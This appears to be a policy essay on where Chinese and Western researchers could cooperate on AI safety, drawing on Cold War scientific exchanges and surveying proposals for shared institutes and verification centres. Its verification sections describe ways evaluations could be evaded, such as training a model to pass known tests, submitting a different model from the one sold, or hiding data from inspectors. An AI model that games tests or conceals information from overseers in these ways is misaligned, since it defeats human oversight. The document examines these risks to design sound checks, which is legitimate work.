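The AI for Good summit, which the ITU organises with the Swiss government, followed from 7 to 10 July. There, CAICT asked organisations around the world to pool their methods and resources for evaluating AI models. CAICT's staff had already been to IDAIS in Shanghai and to the Singapore exchange, so they could take the proposal to people they knew. But sharing an American developer's best tests with a Chinese ministry's research body would raise all the earlier worries about leaking dangerous methods.

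The UN dialogue's current mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Chinese researchers who want to attend will again need American visas.

### What Shanghai offers

Shanghai does not claim to be neutral. Several Chinese ministries founded the World Artificial Intelligence Conference there in 2018, according to Sixth Tone's *China-Proposed Global AI Organization Launched at WAIC*. In July 2026 it attracted 1,568 experts, including 432 foreign speakers, and officials from 102 countries and international organisations (Shanghai government, *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties*, 2026). Xi gave the opening speech. The leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended.

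The conference's priorities were broader than safety. The chair's closing statement focused mostly on innovation, open-source AI and help for developing countries (World Artificial Intelligence Conference, 2026). It also mentioned ethics and data security, but the main complaint in it was that resources and power were unequally shared.

The day before the conference opened, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of WAICO, which Singapore has been invited to join. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that eight more joined soon afterwards. The founders include Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Pakistan, but not the United States or any of its main Western allies. The participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise called WAICO "more of an optics exercise" and said, wrongly, that it had few African members.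 The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) counts ten African countries among the 29 founders.

They had a better case about its commitments. WAICO is supposed to help its members cooperate on developing and governing AI, but in August it was still settling its leadership and rules. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026) describes it as independent and committed to the purposes of the UN Charter, but it is outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026). That is in tension with China's insistence that the UN should lead on governing AI. Until Western countries join, WAICO is better placed to connect China with developing countries than with Western safety researchers.

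The city can still attract those researchers. Yao has argued that its location and pool of talent could make it a world centre for AI safety governance (Yicai Global's *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*). He runs an institute there, so he has an interest in the claim, but the 2025 IDAIS meeting gives it some support. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google to speak more freely about AI's dangers, attended that meeting and then addressed the conference. He suggested that countries should each study how to make AI benevolent and share what they learn (Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*).

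Westerners may also go to learn about China. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials value official safety talks partly for what they reveal about China's advances and vulnerabilities. Scientific visits could be valued for the same reason. This argument may persuade Washington, but it gives Chinese hosts who hear it a reason to tell their guests less.

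Western visitors to Shanghai also lend their reputations to the Chinese state. The city government advertised that 11 winners of the Nobel Prize, Turing Award or Fields Medal had come in 2026. American visitors face stricter export rules in Shanghai than in Singapore, but Chinese researchers can get there much more easily. An Alibaba engineer who needs permission to fly to Singapore can take a train to Shanghai without leaving the country.

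## Neutral meeting places for science in the Cold War

Supporters of AI exchanges between China and the West often point to the Cold War, as Max Tegmark did after the first Singapore meeting and Zhang Hongjiang did at the FutureChina forum. American and Soviet scientists kept in touch for decades through private conferences, a jointly run institute, technical committees and physics laboratories. Some of these contacts helped produce treaties, though usually more slowly and less directly than admirers suggest.

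### The Pugwash conferences

On 9 July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell released a manifesto, signed by Albert Einstein and other scientists, that warned of the dangers of nuclear weapons and recommended a conference of scientists. According to ISYP's *What is Pugwash?*, the Canadian philanthropist Cyrus Eaton offered to host one in his birthplace, the village of Pugwash in Nova Scotia. The first conference took place in 1957. A network of national groups and an international secretariat grew out of it, according to British Pugwash's *Pugwash history*. The scientists soon confined Eaton to funding and logistics because they wanted the conferences to rest on scientific authority.

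Participants came as individuals and spoke mostly off the record, but many could pass on what they heard to senior people in their governments, according to Rethinking Security (2025), a British network of peace organisations. An American physicist could try out an argument on a Soviet academician without committing Washington to it, and the academician could then repeat it to a minister in Moscow. Soviet scientists needed official permission to travel, so presumably the authorities trusted those who came. This made them less independent than the Americans but probably better messengers.

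The conferences were also cheap. The national group in the host country usually paid for the meeting, and the officers worked without pay.

Supporters credit Pugwash with influencing several treaties, but the claim about the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is weaker than it first appears. British Pugwash (2025) traces the "black box" to a Pugwash meeting in 1962, where American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed boxes of instruments that would record tremors on each other's territory and help to detect underground tests without foreign inspectors. The treaty did not cover underground tests. It banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The proposal may still have helped to keep the talks going, and it resembles the monitoring that the two countries accepted nearly 30 years later.

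Pugwash has a better claim to have influenced the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against nuclear missiles. In the 1960s, American scientists argued to their Soviet colleagues that such defences were dangerous because the other side would build more missiles to overcome them. The Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, rejected this argument when he met President Lyndon Johnson in 1967, but his government signed a treaty based on it five years later. Soviet leaders could also have changed their minds because the defences were expensive and might not have worked. There is perhaps an even chance that they would have agreed to the treaty without the scientists.

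Historians may never settle how much the Pugwash conferences achieved. Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, lists the conferences' private nature and the organisation's complex structure among the obstacles to research. Privacy let participants speak freely, but it also left little evidence of the results. Nobel Prize's *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* claims only that the conferences played "useful background roles" in the treaties of the 1960s, which seems about right.

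### A joint institute near Vienna

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), in Laxenburg near Vienna, employed Americans and Soviets in the same building for months or years, whereas Pugwash conferences lasted a few days. Systems analysis uses mathematical models to study large, complicated undertakings, such as a country's energy supply. President Johnson's advisers suggested an East–West institute in 1966, and IIASA's members signed its charter in October 1972. *Scientific Cooperation as a Bridge Across the Cold War Divide* (McDonald, 1998) reconstructs the talks that led to the charter, mostly from American records.

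Johnson gave the task to McGeorge Bundy, the president of the Ford Foundation and his former national security adviser. Bundy's Soviet counterpart was Jermen Gvishiani, a senior science official and Kosygin's son-in-law. The White House hoped contact would help soften Soviet rule, but Bundy left this out of the report he circulated after visiting Moscow and Western capitals in 1967. He argued instead that all advanced economies had to run hospitals, control pollution and manage large enterprises, an argument Gvishiani could use to win support in Moscow.

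A change of American president can threaten such projects. Howard Raiffa, the institute's first director, said in a talk published by IIASA that when Richard Nixon took office, Bundy and Henry Kissinger thought it would embarrass a Republican administration to have a Democrat sign on its behalf. Philip Handler, the president of the US National Academy of Sciences, took over the negotiations.

#### Membership and location

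The most awkward political problem was East Germany, which neither the United States nor West Germany recognised as a state. Gvishiani later explained that the Soviets missed a planning meeting in England in June 1968 because of a dispute over East German participation. The negotiators solved the problem by making academies and similar organisations the members, so that no government had to sign anything. IIASA's *Science Diplomacy* lists the 12 founding organisations, which came from the United States, the Soviet Union, both Germanys and eight other countries.

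Neutrality was only one reason for choosing Austria. The Soviets liked Vienna because it was neutral, close and cheap and seldom had strikes. The Americans preferred London or Paris, and several academics whom Bundy's team hoped to recruit ranked Vienna very low. France eventually offered a site too, but it could match Austria's tax privileges only through a formal agreement between governments. Neither the United States nor West Germany would sign one that included East Germany. Austria also offered more money.

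#### Equal shares

The United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to pay a third of the budget, and the other members would share the rest. On the planned budget of $3 million, the two powers would each pay $1 million and the other ten members would each pay $100,000. The director was American and the chairman of the governing council was Soviet. The voting rules gave each bloc an effective veto, though the council nearly always decided by consensus.

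This arrangement reassured both governments but made the institute hard to run. At first a Soviet deputy, who was often in Moscow, had to countersign every cheque Raiffa wrote. Raiffa therefore paid the start-up costs from a Ford Foundation fund and asked the council to refill it. When the Eastern members and Japan wanted to approve publications in advance, the institute agreed to print a disclaimer that the views were the authors' own.

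Hiring took longer to resolve. At first, Moscow gave Raiffa lists of candidates and could offer more names if he rejected everyone on a list. By the end of his three-year term, he was no longer restricted to a list. All researchers had fixed-term contracts, which limited how long a poor appointment could last.

The institute excluded military subjects and concentrated on problems such as energy, food and water. Raiffa favoured long-range research because he thought governments were less likely to interfere with it. In 1974 the council rejected even a summer exercise on the economics of deep-sea mining because it came too close to the UN negotiations on the law of the sea. People still worked together within these limits. The American demographer James Vaupel and the Russian mathematician Anatoli Yashin met there in 1981 and wrote at least 13 joint papers before they left.

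#### Spying allegations and the American withdrawal

Raiffa assumed that some of his staff had links to intelligence agencies, and he tolerated them. He did no confidential research, so there was nothing secret to steal, and he never locked his office. McDonald thinks the suspected Soviet and East European agents were mostly there to watch their own citizens.

In 1981 a British magazine accused the institute's Soviet secretary, Arkady Belozerov, of spying on North Sea oil exploration. He denied it but resigned at once and went home. By then Ronald Reagan was president and wanted to isolate the Soviet Union. His administration cut the institute's funding, complaining of poor research and a lack of Soviet reciprocity, and later also cited national security. In March 1982 the White House confirmed that it was withdrawing all support. It gave martial law in Poland as a further reason, although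 this was unrelated to anyone's conduct at the institute in Laxenburg.

When McDonald wrote, people still disagreed about how far the Soviets had misused the institute. Some argued that the classified record justified the withdrawal, while others called that record an embarrassment to American intelligence.

The National Academy of Sciences left the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis at the end of 1982, but the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a private learned society, replaced it the next day. In 1983 the American Academy raised $1.15 million, or 57 per cent of the American dues. American companies had helped to maintain the link. The Soviets nearly left too, since many in Moscow saw no reason to pay if Washington did not. Gvishiani persuaded his new superior that they should stay, and his superior persuaded Yuri Andropov, then the head of the KGB.

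British membership lapsed, but the institute survived. The American Academy kept up its membership until the White House renewed its support at the end of 1989. Before then, the Academy could still apply for federal money for particular projects, but security reviews made each application take more than a year.

McDonald, who worked at the institute, considers it a success because Eastern and Western researchers kept producing good work together. But he acknowledges there is little evidence that the understanding they gained affected government policy.

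### The seismologists in Geneva

Seismologists had more influence on a treaty, because governments needed their expertise to detect underground nuclear tests. Sensitive instruments can record the shaking from a test thousands of kilometres away, but it is hard to tell a small test from an earthquake or a mining blast and to estimate its size.

Experts from the two blocs first met in Geneva in July and August 1958 to discuss how to monitor a nuclear test ban. Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* describes a joint Western team facing four Eastern delegations, though the Soviets did nearly all the talking for their side. According to Richards and Zavales's *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, the main technical problems were clear by 1963, but governments did not agree to ban underground tests.

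On 22 July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to design a monitoring network. It met for four weeks a year until 1996 and had only two chairmen. One of them, the Swedish seismologist Ola Dahlman, describes its methods in *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear* (2013). Governments sent the experts and paid for stations, but taking part did not commit them to negotiate a treaty. For political reasons, governments limited the group to seismology.

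By 1978 the experts had agreed on a basic design of more than 50 stations, a system for exchanging data, and international centres to analyse it. In the first large test in 1984, measurements from 75 stations in 37 countries went to experimental centres in Moscow, Stockholm and Washington, which tried to identify and locate the same events. Most of these were natural earthquakes, so the Americans and Soviets could practise together without revealing anything about their weapons. The second large test, in 1991, added a centre in Canberra and direct links between computers. The third began in 1995 with 60 countries and ran until 2000.

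This work gave diplomats a tested design when they negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty between 1994 and 1996. In *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna report that the resulting network detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017. The three worked for NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that helped develop the network. The scientists had solved the technical problem, but the treaty had still not entered into force when the three wrote, because several governments whose ratification it requires had not ratified it.

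### American instruments in Kazakhstan

In the mid-1980s the Reagan administration said that a ban on nuclear tests would be too hard to verify. It also accused the Soviets of breaking a 1974 agreement that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, ten times the explosive power of the Hiroshima bomb.

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private American environmental group, offered to help show that monitoring would work. On 28 May 1986, it and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to put three seismic stations around each country's main test site. The first year would cost about $2.4 million, according to NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986). By July, American scientists had set up instruments in Kazakhstan. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) called this the first Western monitoring station at a Soviet nuclear test site.

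The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had stopped testing in 1985 and wanted to show he was serious, so the Americans got into Kazakhstan fairly easily. The Soviet scientists had more trouble in Nevada. The US government would let them near the proposed sites only if they also watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, a rival measuring method the administration preferred. They declined, so they had to choose the sites from information the Americans supplied.

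#### What the stations showed

Amramina and Pilipenko (2018), who both worked at the Moscow institute that ran the Soviet side, set out the results in a Russian history of the project, *Советско-американский проект по мониторингу подземных ядерных испытаний*. Three stations 200 to 300 kilometres from a test site could detect explosions of about 0.01 kilotons, or ten tonnes of TNT. Soviet seismologists could locate explosions to within three to five kilometres.

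The stations also helped to explain the alleged violations. Seismic waves lose less energy in the rocks of eastern Kazakhstan than in those of Nevada, so at the same distance an explosion in Kazakhstan produced waves more than twice as high as an equally powerful one in Nevada. An analyst who used Nevada as the standard could mistake a legal Soviet test for an illegal one. Soviet and American specialists later checked their estimates against nuclear explosions of known size and, according to Amramina and Pilipenko, found no Soviet test at the site that had broken the limit.

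Amramina and Pilipenko concede that the specialists they interviewed already knew about the difference in the rocks and the power of seismic methods. But governments had been able to pick whichever expert suited them. Soviet censors had even cut articles about the alleged violations out of Western journals, including articles that defended the Soviet Union. A public experiment on both countries' territory was much harder to dismiss.

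NRDC says the project helped persuade the House of Representatives to vote in August 1986 to stop funding all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year. Congress dropped the measure before it became law. In June 1990 the two governments signed a new protocol to the 1974 agreement that allowed on-site inspections and the use of seismic stations in the testing country. The private project was only one of the causes, along with official experiments in 1988 and better relations between the governments.

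A neutral country was unnecessary here because the instruments were most useful at the two rivals' own test sites, and a private organisation made the arrangement that their governments had been unable to make.

### Physics without a policy aim

Physicists also worked together without trying to influence a treaty. The Pakistani physicist Abdus Salam founded the International Centre for Theoretical Physics in Trieste in 1964, mainly to help scientists from poorer countries. In 1965 and 1966 the centre hosted American and Soviet theorists who studied plasma, the hot gas needed for nuclear fusion. Italy belonged to NATO, but Trieste was close to the Yugoslav border and a UN agency backed the centre.

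CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, exchanged scientists with the Soviet-led Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna. In 1970 the two laboratories began holding joint summer schools. Each could keep its own members and a separate budget. A young physicist could spend time at the other laboratory, learn how people there worked, and return to their existing job.

These exchanges suited basic physics because the researchers intended to publish their results anyway. The exchanges are a better precedent for research on why neural networks behave as they do than for tests of whether an AI model can help someone make a weapon.

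### The conditions that helped

Choosing a subject with little military value made cooperation easier at Laxenburg and CERN. Seismologists were able to cooperate even though detecting nuclear tests mattered a great deal to both armed forces, because recordings of earthquakes and chemical explosions revealed nothing about warhead design. Cooperation on a sensitive subject is therefore possible, but the shared material has to be harmless. AI researchers could similarly practise joint testing on leaked passwords before they try anything more dangerous.

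Equal treatment helped most at the start. Equal dues and matching posts let Bundy and Gvishiani tell critics at home that the other side had not taken control. After ten years of working together, the other members tolerated an American partner that paid only about half its share. NRDC's project was unequal from the beginning because the Americans could visit Kazakhstan but the Soviets could not visit Nevada. Both partners still thought it worth continuing.

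None of these projects could have lasted if both governments had set out to stop them. They needed active support most when they began, and later toleration was often enough. Gvishiani was especially valuable because he had access to Soviet leaders. The Singapore exchange has Chinese participants who advise their government, but nobody on the American side seems to have comparable access to the White House.

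Long-term funding gave people time to recover from political crises. IIASA had many members and could turn to private American donors when the US government withdrew. The Geneva group could plan tests years ahead because governments kept renewing its mandate. A one-year grant gives an AI dialogue much less security.

These conditions may look more reliable than they are, because historians tend to study the projects that lasted. Other projects may have had a harmless subject, equal partners and a patient donor but still collapsed after a year.

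### How AI differs

Governments controlled nuclear weapons and employed or funded most of the experts who understood them, but private companies build the leading AI models. A new institute could copy IIASA and admit the American and Chinese academies of sciences, but neither academy can make OpenAI or Alibaba share a model or lend an engineer. Even Soviet institute directors were reluctant to part with their best people, so IIASA's second director, Roger Levien, invited them to Laxenburg to see what their institutes might gain. A company that fears losing an engineer to a competitor would be harder to persuade.

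AI knowledge is also easier to take and use. A physicist who learned something about a bomb still needed uranium or plutonium and a large industrial programme to build one. Someone who copies a model's weights can run it on rented computers almost immediately. IIASA protected itself by having no secrets, but an institute that tests unreleased AI models would hold extremely valuable ones. A smaller version of this problem arose in the 1980s, when American officials worried about IIASA's international computer connections. The institute reconfigured them, and in 1989 two security experts from AT&T Bell Laboratories inspected its systems.

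Monitoring AI development is also harder than monitoring nuclear tests. A nuclear test sends waves through the ground even if the country responsible wants to keep it secret. Training a dangerous AI model produces no comparable signal, and a data centre can look much the same whether it is training a model or serving ordinary customers. An outside examiner would need access to the machines or help from the company that runs them.

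China and the United States trade much more than the United States and the Soviet Union did, which gives Chinese and American companies commercial reasons to keep talking. For many Eastern researchers, a job at Laxenburg was a rare chance to live and work in the West. Chinese researchers have many other ways to meet Americans, including joint papers and American universities, so a new venue adds less than Laxenburg did.

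But trade gives the two governments more ways to put pressure on each other. In 1970 the Soviets hinted that they might join IIASA only if it were exempt from the American embargo on computer exports. The Americans ignored the hint, and the Soviets did not pursue it. Chinese officials would find it much harder to drop the subject of chips, because China's AI companies need many chips and American suppliers want to sell them.

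The two sides also wanted different things from IIASA, which made a bargain possible. Americans had advanced methods of systems analysis that the Soviets wanted to learn, and many people in Washington were happy to teach them. American officials today worry about that kind of transfer in AI, so anyone who proposes a joint institute will have to find something that China wants to learn and Washington is willing to teach.

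## Proposals for a neutral AI research institute

Many people who want governments to do AI research together call for a "CERN for AI", but they mean different things by it. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) sorts these ideas into five concepts. Other proposals are modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The three main designs for Chinese and Western safety researchers are a shared laboratory with its own computing, a jointly governed institute that works without frontier models, and a centre that tests models or checks claims about them. Few of the proposals would include both the United States and China.

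*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) recounts that Ho and colleagues proposed four kinds of international institution in 2023, each with a precedent in an existing organisation. TIME's *We Can Prevent AI Disaster Like We Prevented Nuclear Catastrophe* went further and argued for a single facility called the Multilateral AGI Consortium. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of what people can.) No one else would have been legally allowed to do high-risk research on advanced AI. A government whose companies led the field was never likely to accept such a ban, and most later plans ask for less.

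### A shared laboratory

*Building CERN for AI*, by Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, is the most detailed plan for a shared laboratory. The laboratory would research AI reliability, train large models, and develop applications and chips. It would cost an estimated €30–35 billion over its first three years, funded mostly by the European Union, member countries and companies. The founding members would be EU countries and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. A country's vote could depend partly on how much it had paid.

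The laboratory would publish the weights of its safer models and license those of riskier ones to approved firms. It would keep the weights of the most dangerous models to itself and let customers use them only through its own service. It would do sensitive research in-house, with very few outside collaborators.

This is mainly a plan for Europe to catch up. Neither the United States nor China would be a founding member, and the security rules would probably exclude visitors from Chinese institutions such as Tsinghua first. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, 2025) has a similar aim for mid-sized economies and proposes that they build frontier models together. It puts the United States' share of the world's AI computing at about 75 per cent, China's at 15 per cent and the EU's at 5 per cent.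 A summary, *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, adds that most of the world's top researchers come from outside the two leading countries.

In *The Moonshot*, Leicht doubts that such countries can compete at the frontier, since even well-funded companies just behind the leaders are struggling. The comparison with CERN also has a weakness. Chatham House points out that CERN's members pooled their money to do physics on a scale none could have managed alone. In AI, several private companies have already built the expensive equipment, so a shared laboratory would have to spend billions to reach where they are today.

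### An institute without frontier models

A jointly governed institute could study published models, develop tests and train young researchers. This work would not require access to any company's unpublished model weights, and everyone could see the results. The institute would resemble the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Laxenburg, Austria, which brought together researchers from East and West during the Cold War and had no secrets to protect.

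A neutral research institute has been planned in less detail than the other designs. The closest official proposal comes from scientific advisers to the European Commission, who recommended a research institute spread across Europe to give academics more computing and data. Critics told Science|Business that the proposal was too narrow and had no concrete budget. The institute would also serve scientists who use AI in their work more than those who study its dangers. There seems to be no comparably developed plan for an institute run by Chinese and American members.

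One reason may be that a less ambitious option is available. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) recommends "AI safety in parallel", which he describes as modest and pragmatic. As the phrase suggests, each country would mostly work on safety at home. That would need no treaty, host or common budget, but it would not give Chinese and American researchers a place to work together.

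### A testing or verification centre

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an international body to test the most advanced models before release. Independent technical experts would run it, leading AI companies would pay for it, and each review could last up to 30 days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026). If the danger grew, the body could also coordinate a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI had earlier called for an American-led group to set safety standards. Beijing would probably not trust either body with a Chinese model, especially if American companies provided most of the money.

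Other plans start from an agreement between governments and treat the centre as a way to enforce it. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) combines an international agency with a treaty on secure chips, but it also includes a frontier AI partnership led by the United States and limited to its allies. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that restricts large training runs and dangerous research. They make verification central because the two sides do not trust each other.

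The proposal most closely related to Chinese–Western exchange is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), a paper by a group that includes Chinese, American and British scholars. Safe AI Forum published it on 24 November 2026. The paper examines how to turn a general safety commitment into a claim that somebody can check, and discusses approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. It also considers how the two countries could develop verification tools that both trust. Unlike Hassabis's proposal, it does not call for a particular organisation, and it says that finding acceptable arrangements will take more research, testing and contact with officials and companies.

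### Checking a claim without revealing the model

Suppose an American developer claims that its closed model gives dangerous help with cyberattacks in response to fewer than 1 per cent of requests for it. A Chinese institute wants to check this with its own secret questions. The developer will not share the model's weights, and the institute will not share its questions because the developer could train the model to pass. They ask a centre in Singapore to run the test.

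Trask, Messing and colleagues carried out a simpler version of this in November 2026, described in *Double Blind Evals* (2026). They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model with private weights, in a secure enclave. An enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the computer's owner should not be able to read it. Two outside groups supplied private questions. The non-profit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used unpublished questions from the industry consortium MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions about harmful content in a Singapore setting.

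In the imagined case, the two sides would first agree on the software and on who receives the result. The Singapore centre would then start the enclave, over which it would have no special power except to switch it off. The chip produces a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software, and signs it with a key derived from secret numbers burned into the chip at the factory. Each side compares this hash with the one it expects. If they match, the developer sends in the weights and the institute sends in the questions, both encrypted. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed result and shuts down.

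Both sides may also have secret code. Trask and colleagues let each side hide parts of its program, as long as the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out. A developer can then conceal its model's architecture without being able to extract the questions.

The test needs surprisingly few questions. If the model really gives dangerous help 1 per cent of the time, 300 independent questions have about a 95 per cent chance of catching it at least once, because

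1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

Finding no bad answers in 300 would be reasonable evidence for the claim, provided the questions are typical of what an attacker would ask, though a single bad answer would not disprove it. The developer can't easily judge whether the questions are typical, since they are secret.

Someone also has to mark the answers. In the Google test, AVERI's staff decrypted and read them. That would be unwise when rivals test each other's models for dangerous abilities, because a model that failed would give the examiner the help it should have refused. A second model inside the enclave could mark the answers and release only the total score, but both sides would then have to trust that model.

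#### What both sides would have to trust

The hardware is probably the most difficult part. An enclave protects its users unless the chip's manufacturer and the company that runs the computer work together against them. The Google test used an Intel processor, an Nvidia chip and Google's cloud, all American. A Chinese institute would have to trust these companies not to work together against it, even if Washington ordered them to. A Chinese developer that sent in its own model weights would take an even greater risk.

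The Google test also relied on Google more than the full design would. Google owned the model and the cloud, and its services signed and checked the report on what software was running. AVERI could not inspect all of the code because some of it was proprietary, and outsiders could not rebuild the operating system exactly to confirm its hash. AVERI knew about the proprietary code and accepted the arrangement. Trask and colleagues plan to fix these problems, but a rival government would not accept them until then.

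The centre's staff don't have to be trusted as much as ordinary inspectors because they should never see the model weights or test questions. But they still have physical control of the machine and might help somebody tamper with it. The host government could also force them to let someone in, or to switch off a test whose result would embarrass an ally.

Scale is another problem, because the test ran on one H100 chip, while the largest models need many connected machines and enclaves of that size are not yet available. Encryption slows the computation by less than 5 per cent. Legal agreements and checking each other's code took more effort than the computing. This is an argument for a permanent centre, which could settle the terms once and reuse them.

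Even a perfect test applies only to the copy of the model that the developer uploads. The developer could submit a safe version and sell a different one. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes hardware, not yet available, that could confirm that a training run met agreed rules without disclosing the technical details or exact test scores. Such hardware might link the tested model to the one on sale.

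#### Other ways to check

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. It would remove the need to trust a chip company. However, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) found that in early 2025 a leading type still needed enormous extra computing power and did not hide the model's architecture.

Two or more operators can also run the same calculation and compare results. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes that this works as long as at least one operator is honest. If a Chinese and an American machine can be made to calculate in exactly the same way, a centre could therefore run a test on both, so that neither side could change the result undetected. But this would make the models harder to keep secret, because each side's model would be on a machine the other side had chosen.

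Checking a whole data centre is harder than testing one model. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device on the cables between a data centre and the outside world. The device hashes all the traffic and sends only the hashes to the inspector. The inspector can later select some of the hashes and require the operator to send the original data to a separate facility, which repeats the calculations without showing the inspector the contents. A third country could host that facility.

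No chip in the device needs the trust of both sides. Each side can watch the other's parts through optical splitters, which copy the light in a cable without being able to alter it. The inspector does not have to check everything either. If the operator has misreported a fraction *p* of its records, *k* random checks will find at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*.

With 3,200 checks, an inspector would have a 96 per cent chance of catching an operator who misreports one record in a thousand.

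Cankaya and colleagues have not yet tested the complete device. The operator might also hide information in the model's answers. The design assumes that guards or other monitoring have ruled out any secret connection to the building. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a wider survey of verification methods, warns that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may stop an agreement before the technical limits do. It leaves open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) expects low-tech methods to be critical for an agreement in the near future.

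### Objections to an institute

An institute that studies dangerous AI abilities could spread them, which makes such work hard for rivals to share safely. A verification centre can reduce this risk by releasing only whether a model passed, but a developer told only that its model failed would not know how to fix it. A shared laboratory could investigate the cause, though its staff would have to be trusted with the dangerous details. The European plan addresses this with security levels that limit who takes part, which is little help if the institute is meant to include both rivals.

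Espionage is a related worry, since unreleased weights would be very valuable to any intelligence service. An institute that uses only published models could tolerate suspected spies, as the one at Laxenburg did, and an enclave at least destroys its secrets after each test. A laboratory that trains frontier models would need to guard them for years. Inspectors are another risk if a data centre also does military work, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* advises countries to build AI data centres away from sensitive military sites.

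The host might also use the institute for its own benefit. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* proposes that a country without frontier laboratories should help verify agreements, because it has no company to favour and less use for a rival's secrets. It suggests Australia, but concedes that Beijing is unlikely to see an ally of the United States as neutral. A member can also gain too much influence through its funding. If China and the United States paid equal shares, as the United States and the Soviet Union did at Laxenburg, neither could buy the larger vote that the European plan would give a big contributor.

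Slow decisions would be especially damaging in AI, where a model may be out of date before a council agrees to study it. Petropoulos and colleagues would leave daily decisions to management and restrict politicians to strategy. Programme directors would have three months to develop and defend an idea before it received full support. This could work among friendly governments, but American and Chinese representatives might treat the choice of a director, or even of which model to study, as a strategic question. Decisions are easier for a centre with a narrow task, because its members can agree in advance on the procedure and a deadline, such as Hassabis's 30 days.

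Leading companies have few reasons to join a shared laboratory. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, thinks the main obstacle to a CERN for AI is the lack of a detailed plan that fits the interests of companies and countries. Centre for Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* suggests giving companies dividends, datasets and research. That might attract a smaller firm, but OpenAI would be unlikely to share its best model in exchange for access to a dataset. An independent test is more useful to companies because it gives them a result that customers can believe. Dario Amodei and Altman have both supported letting outside evaluators work inside their companies, though neither has offered that access to a Chinese evaluator. Most companies would probably agree to tests that could delay a release only if the law required it.

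A new institute could also take money and staff from national safety institutes. Britain's has more than 100 technical staff and an annual budget of about £66 million, while its American equivalent gets $10 million a year, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. The European laboratory's average annual spending would fund the British institute for well over a century. Finlay's *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026) recommends strengthening the existing institutes and linking them to the UN's scientific panel. This is sensible for most research, but a verification centre would duplicate less of their work than the other designs, because Beijing would not accept a British certificate for an American model and Washington would not accept a Chinese institute's certificate for a Chinese one.

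### Possible hosts

The table compares four candidates on what a venue has to supply.

| | Singapore | Switzerland | UAE | Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Easy for both sides | Easy for Americans; Chinese visitors need a visa | Easy for both sides | Easy for Americans; mainland visitors need a permit |
| Acceptable host | Works with both governments, but has joined an American-led AI initiative | Legally neutral; both governments have UN missions in Geneva | Increasingly close to Washington | Acceptable to Beijing, but under Chinese sovereignty |
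| Funding | Pays for exchanges and a small testing institute | Funds its own AI research | Funds a large AI university | Funds joint centres, subject to a national security condition |
| Workplace | Universities and a testing institute; new advanced chips need an American licence | Two strong technical universities and a supercomputer | MBZUAI; access to American chips depends on the user | Universities and the Science Park; American rules treat chips as going to China |
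| Continuity | Two exchanges with many of the same planners | CERN since 1954 and permanent UN bodies | A university since 2019, but American chip approvals can expire | Centres funded for four or five years at a time |

Switzerland looks best for a verification centre. Such a centre needs few visitors and, at first, little computing power, so visas matter less than whether both governments will accept its results. Singapore is better for an institute where people work together for months, because it is easier to enter and already has a network of Chinese and Western safety researchers. The Business Times' *Pacing AI development is possible. How can Singapore contribute to this?* proposes Singapore as a convenor and a place to try out verifiable agreements, and the country's safety institute has some relevant experience from the Google test.

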